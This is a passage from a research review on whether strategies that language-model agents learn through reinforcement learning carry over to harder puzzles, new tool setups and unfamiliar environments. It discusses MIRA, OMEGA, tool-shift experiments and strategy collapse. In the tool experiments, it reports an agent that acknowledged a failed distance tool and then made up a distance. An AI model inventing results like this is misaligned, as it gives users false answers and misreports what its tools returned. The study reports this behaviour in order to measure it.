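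The choice of which prompts to keep affects how well they transfer to new games. GEPA, another method for improving prompts, keeps candidates that do well on particular tasks. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the meta-agent, it scored 0.152 on the training games and 0.198 on new ones, while Meta-TTL's search scored 0.164 and 0.232. Lou and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts contained many facts and solutions from the training games, which are of little use elsewhere. Training the same meta-agent's weights with GRPO took 1,920 practice runs, compared with 350 for Meta-TTL's search, and barely raised its score on new games, from 0.168 to 0.174.

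### Learning what to investigate next

A research project also consists of successive attempts, but each one starts where the last left off. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from Meta and two universities, trains a model to choose the next investigation. The system, MIRA, keeps a permanent record of code, results and notes. At each decision, a selector reads extracts from the record and either stops or writes a work order with an objective, an approach and a test of success. A separate agent with no memory of earlier work then carries out the order and adds its findings to the record.

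The separation helps even before any training. With GPT-5.5, MIRA solved all 30 olympiad-level proof problems in each of three trials, while the model on its own averaged 67.1% of the marks. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers made the other systems keep working until they had written as much text as MIRA. On the few problems where a gap remained, the other systems mostly kept repairing the same line of proof, while MIRA more often went back to earlier evidence and tried a different approach.

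MIRA-AC, the trained version, learns only from the decisions and not from the text of the investigations, which is about three times as long. During a project, the agent can measure its progress with a proxy score between 0 and 1 that takes little compute. The reward for a decision is the amount by which it raises the best score so far. Suppose the score starts at 0.4 and the next three investigations reach 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. The rewards are then 0, 0.3 and 0, and the total reward still to come is 0.3 before each of the first two decisions and 0 before the third. The first investigation did not raise the score, but it may have ruled out a mistaken idea and made the second possible.

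To judge whether a decision deserves credit, the model also learns to forecast the total still to come. Each forecast assigns probabilities to the values 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. If the model had forecast 0.2 before the first investigation, the project went better than expected from there, and training makes the decision more likely. The model uses the same weights to make forecasts and choose investigations. These weights start from a version already trained to forecast on all four of the study's environments.

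Those environments involve finding a formula that fits data, discovering physical laws, improving small neural networks, and, in BNLearn, working out which variables in a dataset influence which others. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on proxy scores in a single environment raised the number of solved tasks from 50 to 60 out of 100 in formula-finding and from 8 to 10 in physics. In the network task, the trained version beat the untrained one in 58 of 100 comparisons. These counts come from a separate final evaluation that the agent can't see while it works.

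BNLearn gave very different results. Untrained MIRA solved 76 of 100 tasks, and the trained versions solved the following numbers:

| Training | Rewarded by the proxy score | Rewarded by final success |
|---|---|---|
| On BNLearn, with a separate model for forecasts | 76 | 82 |
| On BNLearn, with one shared model (MIRA-AC) | 48 | 56 |
| On the other three environments, with one shared model | 84 | Not tested |

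Training MIRA-AC on BNLearn made it much worse, while training it on the other environments seems to have made it better. A misleading proxy score can't fully explain the drop, because performance also dropped when training rewarded final success. The design with a separate forecasting model avoided the drop in both cases, so the shared design may be responsible. Samanta and colleagues compare the designs only as wholes, and their tests don't establish the cause.

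Samanta and colleagues present the score of 84 as evidence that decisions learned elsewhere transfer to BNLearn. Its subject matter is quite far from that of the other three, although the system, the form of the work orders and the tools for running investigations stay the same. The test could clearly show a failure, given the scores of 48 and 56. But BNLearn was only partly new to the model. The model hadn't been trained to choose investigations on BNLearn, but it had practised forecasting on BNLearn projects, and that practice updated the same weights. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge this exposure. Testing the model between the forecasting practice and the decision training would show how much each stage contributed.

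The gain could also be due to chance. With 100 tasks per run, the difference between 76 and 84 has a standard error of about 6 points if the two runs are independent. The drop to 48 is far too large to be likely by chance. But a language model that compared 400 pairs of projects across the four environments found that the trained agents worked differently. The share of projects with a test designed to tell competing ideas apart rose from 16.8% to 28.0%, and the share that got stuck on minor variations of a failing idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%. The researchers caution that these labels don't establish that the new habits caused better results.

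Samanta and colleagues ran a cleaner test of transfer on the forecasts alone. They trained forecasting models on three of the four environments and tested them on the remaining one, holding out each environment in turn. These models forecast the progress of unfamiliar projects more accurately than models without that training, both immediately and after adapting to a few projects from the new environment. After five such projects, their typical error was 0.053 lower on the 0-to-1 scale. Some signs that a project can still improve therefore seem to be common to all four environments, but recognising them is easier than knowing which investigation to run next.

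## Do trained strategies carry over to unseen problems and environments?

Most transfer results so far come from papers that introduce a training method, and the method's developers also chose the tests. Other groups have measured what carries over from standard training methods, mainly GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. A large share of the improvement usually carries over to harder problems of the same kind. Results are mixed when new problems combine familiar skills, and the improvement is close to zero when problems need a different approach. In new environments, trained agents score a few points higher on average than before training, but some score lower.

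*OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues, separates three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory generalisation means solving harder versions of a familiar problem, compositional means combining skills learned separately, and transformative means finding a new approach when the practised one doesn't work.

### Harder problems of the same kind

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applies these categories to programming tasks where a model writes code to simulate motion. The exploratory test has six problem families at four difficulty levels, with 100 prompts for each combination. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved almost no problems outside the training distribution. Afterwards it solved some easy, medium and hard variants, but the gains shrank as difficulty rose.

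*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with agents in five text environments. Two of them, WebShop and ALFWorld, appeared in the previous section. In SearchQA the agent answers factual questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid to find objects. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They classed tasks as easy or hard by how well the 7B model did on them before training, then trained on one class and tested on both. The table gives the 7B model's scores on hard test tasks, out of 100 and averaged over eight attempts per task.

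| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, agents trained only on easy tasks improved on hard tasks over 90% as much as agents trained directly on hard tasks. In SearchQA, they improved 64% as much.

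However, a "hard" task here is one that the untrained model often failed, and the cause may have had little to do with the task itself. In one WebShop example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box. An agent that stops doing this will improve on easy and hard tasks alike. Training also made agents more direct. After practising on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model took 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8. These results show that good habits for one environment carry over between its tasks, but they don't show that a problem-solving strategy holds up as problems grow. (The next section covers string puzzles on which a model's strategy does not.)

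Xi and colleagues also recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, which they say works best in most cases. In their results, this order gave the highest overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

### New combinations of known skills

To test whether a model can combine skills, researchers need to know which skills it has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made sure of this by teaching the skills themselves. Each skill is the ability to predict what one string function does. Suppose *f* reverses a string and *g* writes it twice. Then *f* turns "abc" into "cba", and *g*(*f*("abc")) is "cbacba". The functions have names like func_16, which reveal nothing about what they do. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages, which a 2025 blog summary of the paper describes:

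1. The model saw the definition of a single function, predicted its output on random strings, and trained on its own correct answers.
2. The prompts no longer included the definitions. The model trained with GRPO on single functions (Level 1), with or without some pairs of nested functions (Level 2).

When the second stage used only Level 1 problems, the model got better at single functions but still failed to combine them. Adding some Level 2 problems also improved its performance on deeper nesting than it had seen in training. Replacing GRPO with further training on the model's own correct answers did not produce this improvement.

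The work also bears on the third section's question of whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. When both models had many attempts, the model without reinforcement learning nearly caught up on single functions and, to a lesser extent, on pairs, but the trained model kept a large lead on chains of three or more. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new abilities because they tested problems that the original model could already solve fairly often.

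A model can improve on longer chains without getting better at composition, though. Suppose it applies each function correctly 90% of the time and has no other difficulty with chains. It will get 81% of two-function chains right and 43% of eight-function chains. If training raises its accuracy per function to 98%, its score on eight-function chains rises to 85%, even though it has learned nothing new about combining functions. In the Level 1 result, practice on single functions did not lead to composition, which counts against this explanation for the step from one function to two. It is less clear how much of the gain on deeper chains comes from more reliable execution.

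Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse composition with the ability to handle longer problems. They study Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and record each solution as a tree of operations. The expressions (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) and ((*a* + *b*) × *c*) + *d* use the same number of operations but have trees of different shapes. Tracking success for each tree shape therefore helps separate the effect of structure from that of length.

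Two later projects use stricter versions of the string test. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves out functions that duplicate others or rarely change the string, because a chain containing them is easier than it looks. It also puts all orderings of the same functions in either the training set or the test set, so that a model can't train on *f* followed by *g* and then be tested on *g* followed by *f* as if it were a new problem. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of the original functions and calls a combination out-of-distribution only if it was absent from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In agreement with the original finding, it reports that reinforcement learning substantially improves performance on unfamiliar combinations, while supervised fine-tuning often keeps models close to the reasoning they have seen.

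The conflict with the modular arithmetic experiments in the third section, where reinforcement learning did not teach composition from scratch, may be due to the length of the chains at the start of training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three to five parts, while Yuan and colleagues included chains of two. A model may need to receive some rewards on two-part chains before it can receive any on three-part chains. Starting the modular arithmetic model on two-part chains would test this.

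Results in mathematics are weaker. In *OMEGA*'s compositional test, models practised two skills separately and then faced problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed to combine them. They seemed to succeed only when the two skills were conceptually close and they had practised both enough.

*RL Grokking Recipe* reports better results in code, where the trained model could combine simulation skills it had learned separately. It attributes the contrast with *OMEGA* to how the skills combine. Merging code is often enough to join two simulations, while connecting two mathematical skills may require a new step of reasoning. The string functions differ from most mathematical problems in a similar way, because the expression *g*(*f*(*x*)) specifies which functions to use and in what order. In most mathematical problems,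 the model has to work out the plan itself before carrying it out.

### Problems that need a different approach

Models did worst on problems that didn't suit the method they had practised. In *OMEGA*'s transformative test, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings after reinforcement learning, although it rose on the training problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports scores near zero for qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as paths that repeat exactly. To solve these, the model must discover properties of the motion that it didn't need for the training problems.

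These tests could have detected a benefit but not harm, because the scores started near zero and had almost no room to fall. The scores also don't distinguish between a model that kept using its old method and one that tried a new method but carried it out badly.

Yuan and colleagues found more transfer when a new task looked different but required skills the model already had. They tested models trained on string functions on Countdown, where the goal is to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. The main comparison was between two models that had learned the basic skills for both tasks, only one of which had also practised combining string functions through reinforcement learning. That model did significantly better on Countdown, even though it had not practised combinations there.

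Countdown also requires the model to find the right combination, which the string task does not. But the higher score has other possible explanations. Reinforcement learning on strings may have taught the model to work more carefully or at greater length, and either would help with arithmetic. A fair control would be a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on single string functions and then tested on Countdown.

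### Agents in new environments

The new tasks for LaMer and META-TTL in the previous section mostly kept the commands the agents had practised with. Xi and colleagues changed the commands too, by training a separate agent in each of five environments and testing it in all five. For example, a WebShop agent searches and clicks, a TextCraft agent collects and crafts items, and a BabyAI agent turns, moves and picks things up. The table shows the change from the untrained model in points, with the 3B model first and the 7B model second. Bold figures are for the environment used in training.

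| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+72.6 / +57.9** | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | **+18.1 / +14.9** | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | **+59.4 / +47.3** | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | **+78.6 / +65.4** | +2.9 / +5.9 |
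| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | **+24.7 / +21.8** |

In unseen environments, the 3B model gained 3.32 points on average and the 7B model gained 3.44, compared with 50.7 and 41.5 in their training environments. Of the 40 results in unseen environments, 12 were declines.

Training in other environments raised average scores on WebShop, TextCraft and BabyAI by 4 to 11 points, depending on the model, but didn't raise them on SearchQA or ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that SearchQA and ALFWorld are difficult because they accept only exact commands and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command. But TextCraft also checks commands strictly and rewards only complete success, and its scores still improved in most cases, so this can't be the whole explanation.

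The largest loss was on WebShop, where training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. However, the 3B model also trained with the list, and its WebShop score rose by 13.1 points. The 7B model also improved on TextCraft and ALFWorld, which, like WebShop, provide no list. Dependence on the list may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why the loss occurred in only one environment and one model.

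More generally, the results for one model do little to predict the results for the other. Across the 20 pairs of different environments, the correlation between the two models' changes is about −0.06, and only about 0.3 without the pair from BabyAI to WebShop. The averages for each target environment are more consistent, so it seems easier to predict how hard it is to transfer to a particular environment than how much training in another one helps. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of the variation is chance.

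An automated analysis using GPT-5-mini gives some idea of what goes wrong. On WebShop, agents trained elsewhere had forgotten or contradicted their earlier steps in 21.9% of failures, compared with 4.3% for agents trained on WebShop. The agents trained elsewhere also failed more often overall, so the gap in how often the two groups made these errors is larger than the percentages suggest.

Xi and colleagues then trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. The agents mostly kept what they had learned in the first environment. The largest loss was about 9 points, on TextCraft after later training in SearchQA. Scores in the second environment matched or exceeded those of agents trained only there in 5 of the 20 cases, and most of the others fell short by less than three points. The researchers' statement that these scores matched or exceeded those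 of agents trained only there is therefore only approximately true.

The order of training had a large effect on some unseen environments. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft. With the order reversed, it scored 25.0, below the untrained model's 33.6. Training in SearchQA after BabyAI also raised the WebShop score from 10.3 to 33.7, so the damage from BabyAI was reversible, at least in this case, without any practice on WebShop.

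### Changing one part of the environment at a time

Moving from one of these environments to another changes the requests, the commands and the feedback at once. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose paper on cascading shifts appears in the first section, changed them separately. Their agents answer questions about places in Beijing by calling 12 tools. The places' names and phone numbers are random strings, so a model can't answer from memory. The main lookup tools go only from name to coordinates, from coordinates to phone number, and from phone number to name, so an agent that has a place's phone number must look up its name before it can find the coordinates.

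Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples and by GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent on 880 test questions at the end of training. Where they altered one tool at a time, the table gives the average across those tools.

| What changes in the test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3 | 91.4 |
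| The question is indirect or colloquial | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Irrelevant text surrounds the question | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| A random code replaces a tool's name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| A tool keeps its name, but its description rules out its old use | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| A tool fails, and another can do the job | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| A tool fails, and the error message names a replacement | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| A price tool applies a different discount | 72.7 | 92.4 |
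| The tools work in the opposite direction | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Questions and tools move from places to medical services | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning was much better than the supervised agent at using new information about its tools. When an error message named a replacement tool, its accuracy fell by only 2 points, while the supervised agent's fell by 25. In some of these cases, the supervised agent ignored the message and continued as if the call had worked. Lv and colleagues suggest that this is because every worked example in its training showed a successful call. During reinforcement learning, the other agent met errors caused by its own actions and received less reward if it ignored them.

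But reinforcement learning made the agent more sensitive to wording. Adding irrelevant text around the question lowered its accuracy by 30 points, compared with 7 for the supervised agent. The altered questions were still answerable, since an early version of the supervised agent got 84.7% of them right. So an agent can adapt well to changes in its tools but still have trouble recognising a familiar request in a longer message.

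Both agents did poorly when the tools were reversed so that, for example, a tool that had returned the name for a phone number now returned the phone number for a name. The tool descriptions explained the change, but both agents often acted as if the tools still worked the old way. Further reinforcement learning hardly helped. Between steps 80 and 280, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 91.4% on the original test, but only from 41.3% to 43.6% with reversed tools. That is still about twice the untrained model's 20.2%, so the training transferred partially. The supervised agent showed negative transfer earlier in training, when its accuracy fell as low as 13.4%, below the untrained model's.

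Both agents also struggled to refuse questions they couldn't answer. When the distance tool failed and there was no alternative, the agent trained by reinforcement learning sometimes acknowledged the failure but then made up a distance. Every question in its training had an answer, so it had never earned a reward for refusing.

The controlled tests use a small, artificial set of tools. To check whether the results depended on that set, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real online service for driving distances and retrained both agents. They found the same patterns on the shifts they retested. They did not retest reversed tools or the move to medical services.

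### Did a strategy move, or only a score?

An agent's score can rise in a new setting just because it writes valid commands, wastes fewer turns or makes fewer mistakes, so a higher score doesn't show that a strategy carried over. To show that, researchers need to examine what the agent did, ideally both in a setting where the strategy would work and in one where it would fail.

The tool experiments come closest to testing this. In the medical test, every tool has new wording but the same role, so the old order of calls still works. The agent trained by reinforcement learning kept 96% of its accuracy there. When the tools were reversed, the old order no longer worked, and the agent's accuracy halved. Together with the examples of agents still assuming the old order, this suggests that the agent had learned a particular order of calls, which it could follow when the tools were reworded, but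 was much less able to plan a different one.

Xi and colleagues offer more limited evidence that strategies carry over from SearchQA to WebShop. Training in SearchQA raised WebShop scores by 7.7 and 18.5 points. In their example, the agent trained in SearchQA searched for key details instead of pasting in the whole request, and chose the right product. The agent seems to have used a search strategy in a new environment, but we can't tell from one selected example how often this happened. Training in WebShop raised SearchQA scores by only about 2 points, though there was less to gain, since even training in SearchQA itself raised them by only 15 to 18.

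On the string functions, a correct answer is good evidence of composition, because a model is very unlikely to guess the output of a long chain. The Countdown result is weaker evidence, because several habits could have produced the higher score.

| Shift | Study and model | Result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks in the same environment | Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Training on easy tasks added 11 to 68 points on hard ones | The score rose |
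| Harder simulation programs | *RL Grokking Recipe* | Gains shrank as difficulty rose | The score rose |
| Longer chains of known string functions | Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Improvement beyond the trained depth | A strategy moved, but the problem supplied the plan |
| Two mathematical skills in one problem | *OMEGA* | Failure in almost all cases | Little transfer |
| From string functions to Countdown | Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Higher score than without practice at combining | The score rose; a strategy may have moved |
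| Problems needing a new approach | *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* | Near zero in most cases | No sign of a new strategy |
| New agent environment | Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | +3.32 and +3.44 points on average, with 12 losses in 40 | Mostly changes in score, with one example of a strategy moving |
| Same tool structure, new subject | Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning | 91.4% to 87.8% | A strategy moved |
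| Same subject, reversed tools | Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning | 91.4% to 43.6% | The old strategy often persisted where it no longer worked |

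## How can a strategy learned in training disappear on harder problems?

In strategy collapse, a model drops a learned strategy on problems where it would still work. This is the opposite of what happened in the reversed-tools test, where an agent kept using a familiar order of calls after it had stopped working. Pang and Wang found an example of strategy collapse with puzzles like the digit puzzle in the first section. They trained a model until it solved about 90% of the puzzles, mostly by working backward. It solved 6% of the puzzles least like those in training, and worked backward in fewer than half of its attempts at them.

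### The puzzles and the four shifts

Each prompt contains the Python code of a function, a target string of digits, and a request for several different inputs that the function turns into the target. The functions are many-to-one, so a target usually has more than one valid input. For example, one function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first, so 20 and 31 both become 22. The checker runs the function on each submitted input and accepts any that produce the target.

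Pang and Wang wrote 24 of these functions, trained the model on 18 and kept the other 6 for testing. The training puzzles had targets of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. The in-distribution test has the same sizes but uses the six held-out functions, so the model can't succeed by remembering how to undo a particular function. These functions are still close relatives of the trained ones, and the researchers deliberately made them easier. Four other tests change the puzzles further:

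- More Answers asks for three to six inputs.
- Longer Outputs has targets of six to ten digits.
- A combined test makes both of these changes.
- Length Change uses six functions from a new family, whose outputs are one digit longer or shorter than their inputs. The sample prompt from this test has a nine-digit target and asks for three inputs, so these puzzles also seem to be larger than those in training.

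Each test has 1,024 puzzles. If a puzzle asks for *k* inputs and the model submits *m*, of which *c* are correct and different from one another, the score is

$$\text{acc} = \frac{\min(c, k)}{\max(k, m)}$$

When a puzzle asks for three inputs, a model that submits three answers and gets two right scores 67%. If it submits ten guesses and gets three right, it scores only 30%, so it can't raise its score by padding the list.

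Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 200 updates, using 16 attempts per puzzle and discarding groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. The score above made up 90% of the reward, and correct formatting made up the rest. Each attempt could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

### One puzzle solved two ways

One of the held-out functions keeps a running total of the input's digits, retaining only the total's last digit. After each digit, it squares the total and outputs the last digit of the square. For the input 318, the running totals are 3, 4 and 2 (4 + 8 = 12, which is cut to 2). Their squares are 9, 16 and 4, so the output is 964.

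Derivation finds inputs for 964 by working backward:

1. A square ending in 9 comes from a total of 3 or 7, one ending in 6 comes from 4 or 6, and one ending in 4 comes from 2 or 8.
2. Pick one total for each position, such as 3, 4 and 2.
3. The first digit of the input is the first total, 3. The second must raise the total from 3 to 4, so it is 1. The third must take it from 4 to 12, so it is 8. The input is 318.
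4. For a second answer, change the last total to 8. The input is then 314.

Two possible totals at each of three positions give eight solutions. Enumeration instead runs 000, 001, 002 and so on through the function, finding 314 on the 315th try and 318 on the 319th.

Attempts often mix derivation and enumeration. Pang and Wang count an attempt as derivation if equations determine most of the digits, even if the model guesses a few, and as enumeration if the model guesses whole strings and then checks them. Gemini-3.0-Flash, a language model, labeled all the attempts, right or wrong. In a random sample of 100, its labels matched the researchers' 96 times.

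The judge also had a third label, for attempts that got stuck repeating themselves. Its instructions were to use this label if most of an attempt's tokens went to repetition, even if the attempt began with valid derivation. In the main results, these loops count as enumeration, so an attempt that started by working backward and then got stuck may appear as a failure to work backward.

### From 90% to 6%

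The trained model, which Pang and Wang call Mono, used derivation in 85% of its attempts on the in-distribution test. Its accuracy stayed above 80% on More Answers. On the three harder tests, its use of derivation fell below 50%, and on Length Change its accuracy was 6%. In most of the failures, the model kept trying digits until it reached the token limit.

New functions can't be the whole explanation. Longer Outputs uses the same six functions as the in-distribution test, and its longer targets were enough to make derivation much less common. In the modular arithmetic experiments in the third section, however, a model kept choosing the right strategy on longer problems, perhaps because the wording of each problem made the right choice obvious.

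Some Length Change puzzles are easy to solve by derivation. In the sample prompt, the function adds the first and last digits of the input to make the new first digit, drops the last digit, and then replaces every remaining digit with its remainder after division by 5. The target is 424331344. Putting a 0 on the end gives a valid input, 4243313440, because the function adds the 0 to the first digit and then removes it. Lowering the first digit of that input by 1 and raising the last by 1 gives another. Someone guessing ten-digit strings at random would need about 2 million tries, on average, to find a solution.

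A model may still enumerate because it can't find a way to work backward. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) examined how language models solve brainteasers, and it too used a model to label their strategies. Models used brute force more often on problems whose human solutions they couldn't summarise accurately. Mono's in-distribution score shows that it could derive inputs for short targets and familiar kinds of function, but not that it could have done so on Length Change.

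The token limit makes the cause harder to identify. More tokens would do little to help a model guessing ten-digit strings, but they might let a model finish a long derivation that was still making progress. Pang and Wang tried a shorter limit in training, as described below, but don't report tests with a longer one.

Pang and Wang's evidence of collapse comes from one model, chosen because the puzzles were at the edge of its ability. They excluded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as too weak because it solved only 27.1% of in-distribution puzzles after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as too strong because it reached 97.8% after just 20 updates. These exclusions make sense for a study of how training shapes strategies, but they leave open whether other models would show the same collapse. The paper gives no strategy results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which might have kept working backward on the harder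 tests.

### Adding puzzles with one solution

Pang and Wang then trained a second model, Mixed, on equal numbers of the original puzzles and puzzles with exactly one solution. The added puzzles use one-to-one (bijective) functions, such as one that reverses the input and adds 1 to each digit, with 9 becoming 0. If the target is 205, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 194, and reversing that gives 491, with no choices to make along the way.

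The researchers ran the comparison three times, with different random seeds and samples of training data. These are the results on Length Change, in percent:

| Run | Mono, accuracy | Mono, derivation | Mixed, accuracy | Mixed, derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0 | 48.0 | 25.2 | 91.6 |
| Seed 0 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 21.6 | 95.1 |
| Seed 1 | 4.1 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 93.2 |

The effect is large and consistent across the runs, though Mixed still fails most of the puzzles. Both models score 91% to 92% on the in-distribution test, so that test does not reveal the difference between them. The added puzzles require one answer and use functions that preserve length, so they are less like the Length Change test than the original training puzzles are.

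Control experiments tested other explanations for Mixed's advantage. Adding many-to-one functions to Mono's training until it had as many functions as Mixed did not produce the same benefit, so the number of different functions alone doesn't explain it. Mixed learned more slowly at first but ended with a slightly higher training reward, which suggests its training puzzles weren't harder overall. With a different set of many-to-one functions, Mixed again did better than Mono on the shifted tests, although those functions were easier and Mono's performance fell less.

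However, the main results suggest that choosing derivation more often accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. Mono used derivation in 48% of its attempts on Length Change and scored 6% overall, so at most 12.5% of its derivation attempts were correct. The same calculation gives at most 27.5% for Mixed. If Mono had used derivation as often as Mixed, but still succeeded on 12.5% of those attempts, it would have scored about 11%. On this rough estimate, using derivation more often accounts for less than a third of the 19-point gain, and carrying it out better accounts for the rest. More frequent use would account for a larger share if the puzzles on which Mono enumerated were easier to solve by derivation than the others.

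The added puzzles may have improved this skill directly by giving the model practice at undoing additions that wrap around. They also differ from the original puzzles in two ways, because they use one-to-one functions and ask for a single answer. Training on the original functions with requests for a single answer would help separate the two effects.

Pang and Wang also trained models on one-solution and original puzzles in ratios of 1:3 and 3:1. Derivation became more common as the share of one-solution puzzles rose, but the equal mixture was the most accurate. They examined 128 shifted puzzles on which the three models' results differed. The 3:1 model gave too few answers on 11.7% of them and made execution errors on 32.8%, compared with 24.2% for the equal mixture.

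In one case, the 3:1 model chose the right strategy but stopped carrying it out partway through. The target was 119641 and the function was the running-total one described above. The model reasoned that it needed to find totals with the right squares, worked out the first few, wrote that it would solve the others similarly, and answered 102864 and 926844. Those inputs give 119191 and 119519, which match the target's first three digits but not the fourth.

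### When does the model commit to a strategy?

Pang and Wang also looked for the choice of strategy inside the models. They recorded the activations of one layer at several points in each attempt, starting just before the model began to reason. They then trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, to predict from these activations whether the attempt would count as derivation or enumeration.

A probe can do well just by recognising the function, because models enumerate more on some functions than on others. The researchers therefore compared the probe with a baseline in which they shuffled the strategy labels among puzzles with the same function and test set. This baseline reached 76% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two strategies. If they had shuffled all the labels together, the baseline would have been 50%, and the probe's lead over it would have looked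 much larger.

For Mono, the probe beat the stricter baseline before the reasoning started (p < 0.001), but for Mixed it did so only after the model had analysed the function. Pang and Wang suggest that Mono may start with a preselected behaviour, while Mixed's behaviour depends more on the problem.

But Mono has already read the whole prompt when it starts reasoning, and at that point its attempts differ only in their prompts. The probe can beat the baseline only if Mono's strategy depends on something in the individual puzzle, such as the length of the target. So the result fits a choice made on first reading the puzzle better than a habit that ignores it. The later signal in Mixed is also harder to interpret, because Mixed seldom enumerated on Length Change, so the probe had few examples of enumeration to learn from there.

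A probe can't show whether the model could have carried out the other strategy. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested a similar question on Countdown, the number puzzle from the previous section. They listed every solution to each puzzle and grouped them by their first number and operation. In one reinforcement learning run with Qwen2.5-3B, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5% between steps 50 and 275, while the share of all solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

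The researchers then supplied an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 \*", and let the model continue. For groups of solutions that the trained model rarely started, this raised the rate of reaching a solution in the group from 1.8% to 21.2%. Some increase is inevitable, since the model usually starts on a different group without the opening. The earlier checkpoint provides better evidence that the skill remained. It completed solutions from a supplied opening only 11.3% of the time, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it had become less likely to begin them.

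Zhou and Li studied puzzles of the kind used in training, and their groups are much narrower than general strategies. Even so, their result makes it plausible that Mono could still work backward on puzzles where it enumerated. Starting Mono's Length Change attempts with a line or two of derivation would test this.

### Why might training favour derivation?

Pang and Wang explain the remedy by how much information each token contributes. Let 𝒴 be the set of candidate answers and 𝒴\* the set of correct ones. Finding a correct answer takes

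$$D = \log_2\frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{|\mathcal{Y}^*|}$$

bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. If an attempt has at most *T* tokens and each one chooses among at most *b* options, it can supply at most *T* log<sub>2</sub> *b* bits, and it needs at least *D*. The table compares puzzles with one solution to running-total puzzles that have two possible totals at every position.

| | Six-digit input | Ten-digit input |
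|---|---|---|
| Candidate strings | 1 million | 10 billion |
| *D* with one solution | 19.9 bits | 33.2 bits |
| *D* for the running-total puzzle | 13.9 bits | 23.2 bits |
| Digits to work out by derivation | 6 | 10 |
| Random guesses per solution, running-total puzzle | 15,625 | 9.8 million |

When a puzzle has only one solution, each digit the model derives provides 3.3 bits of information. Going from six digits to ten adds four steps to the derivation. A failed guess among a million possible strings rules out only one of them and provides about 0.0000014 bits. On the running-total puzzle, going from six digits to ten makes random guessing take 625 times as long.

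The same arithmetic suggests why one-solution puzzles help. If each guess takes 30 tokens (an invented figure), an attempt has room for 273 guesses. Random guessing would then solve a four-digit running-total puzzle about 35% of the time if the puzzle has 16 solutions, but less than 3% of the time if it has only one. Adding one-solution puzzles therefore reduces how often guessing earns a reward in training.

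The theory also has to explain how a reward for the final answer can favour good steps along the way. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the current model, continuing from a partial attempt *s*, ends with a right answer. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the advantage of the token *a<sub>t</sub>* written at step *t* is

$$A(s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

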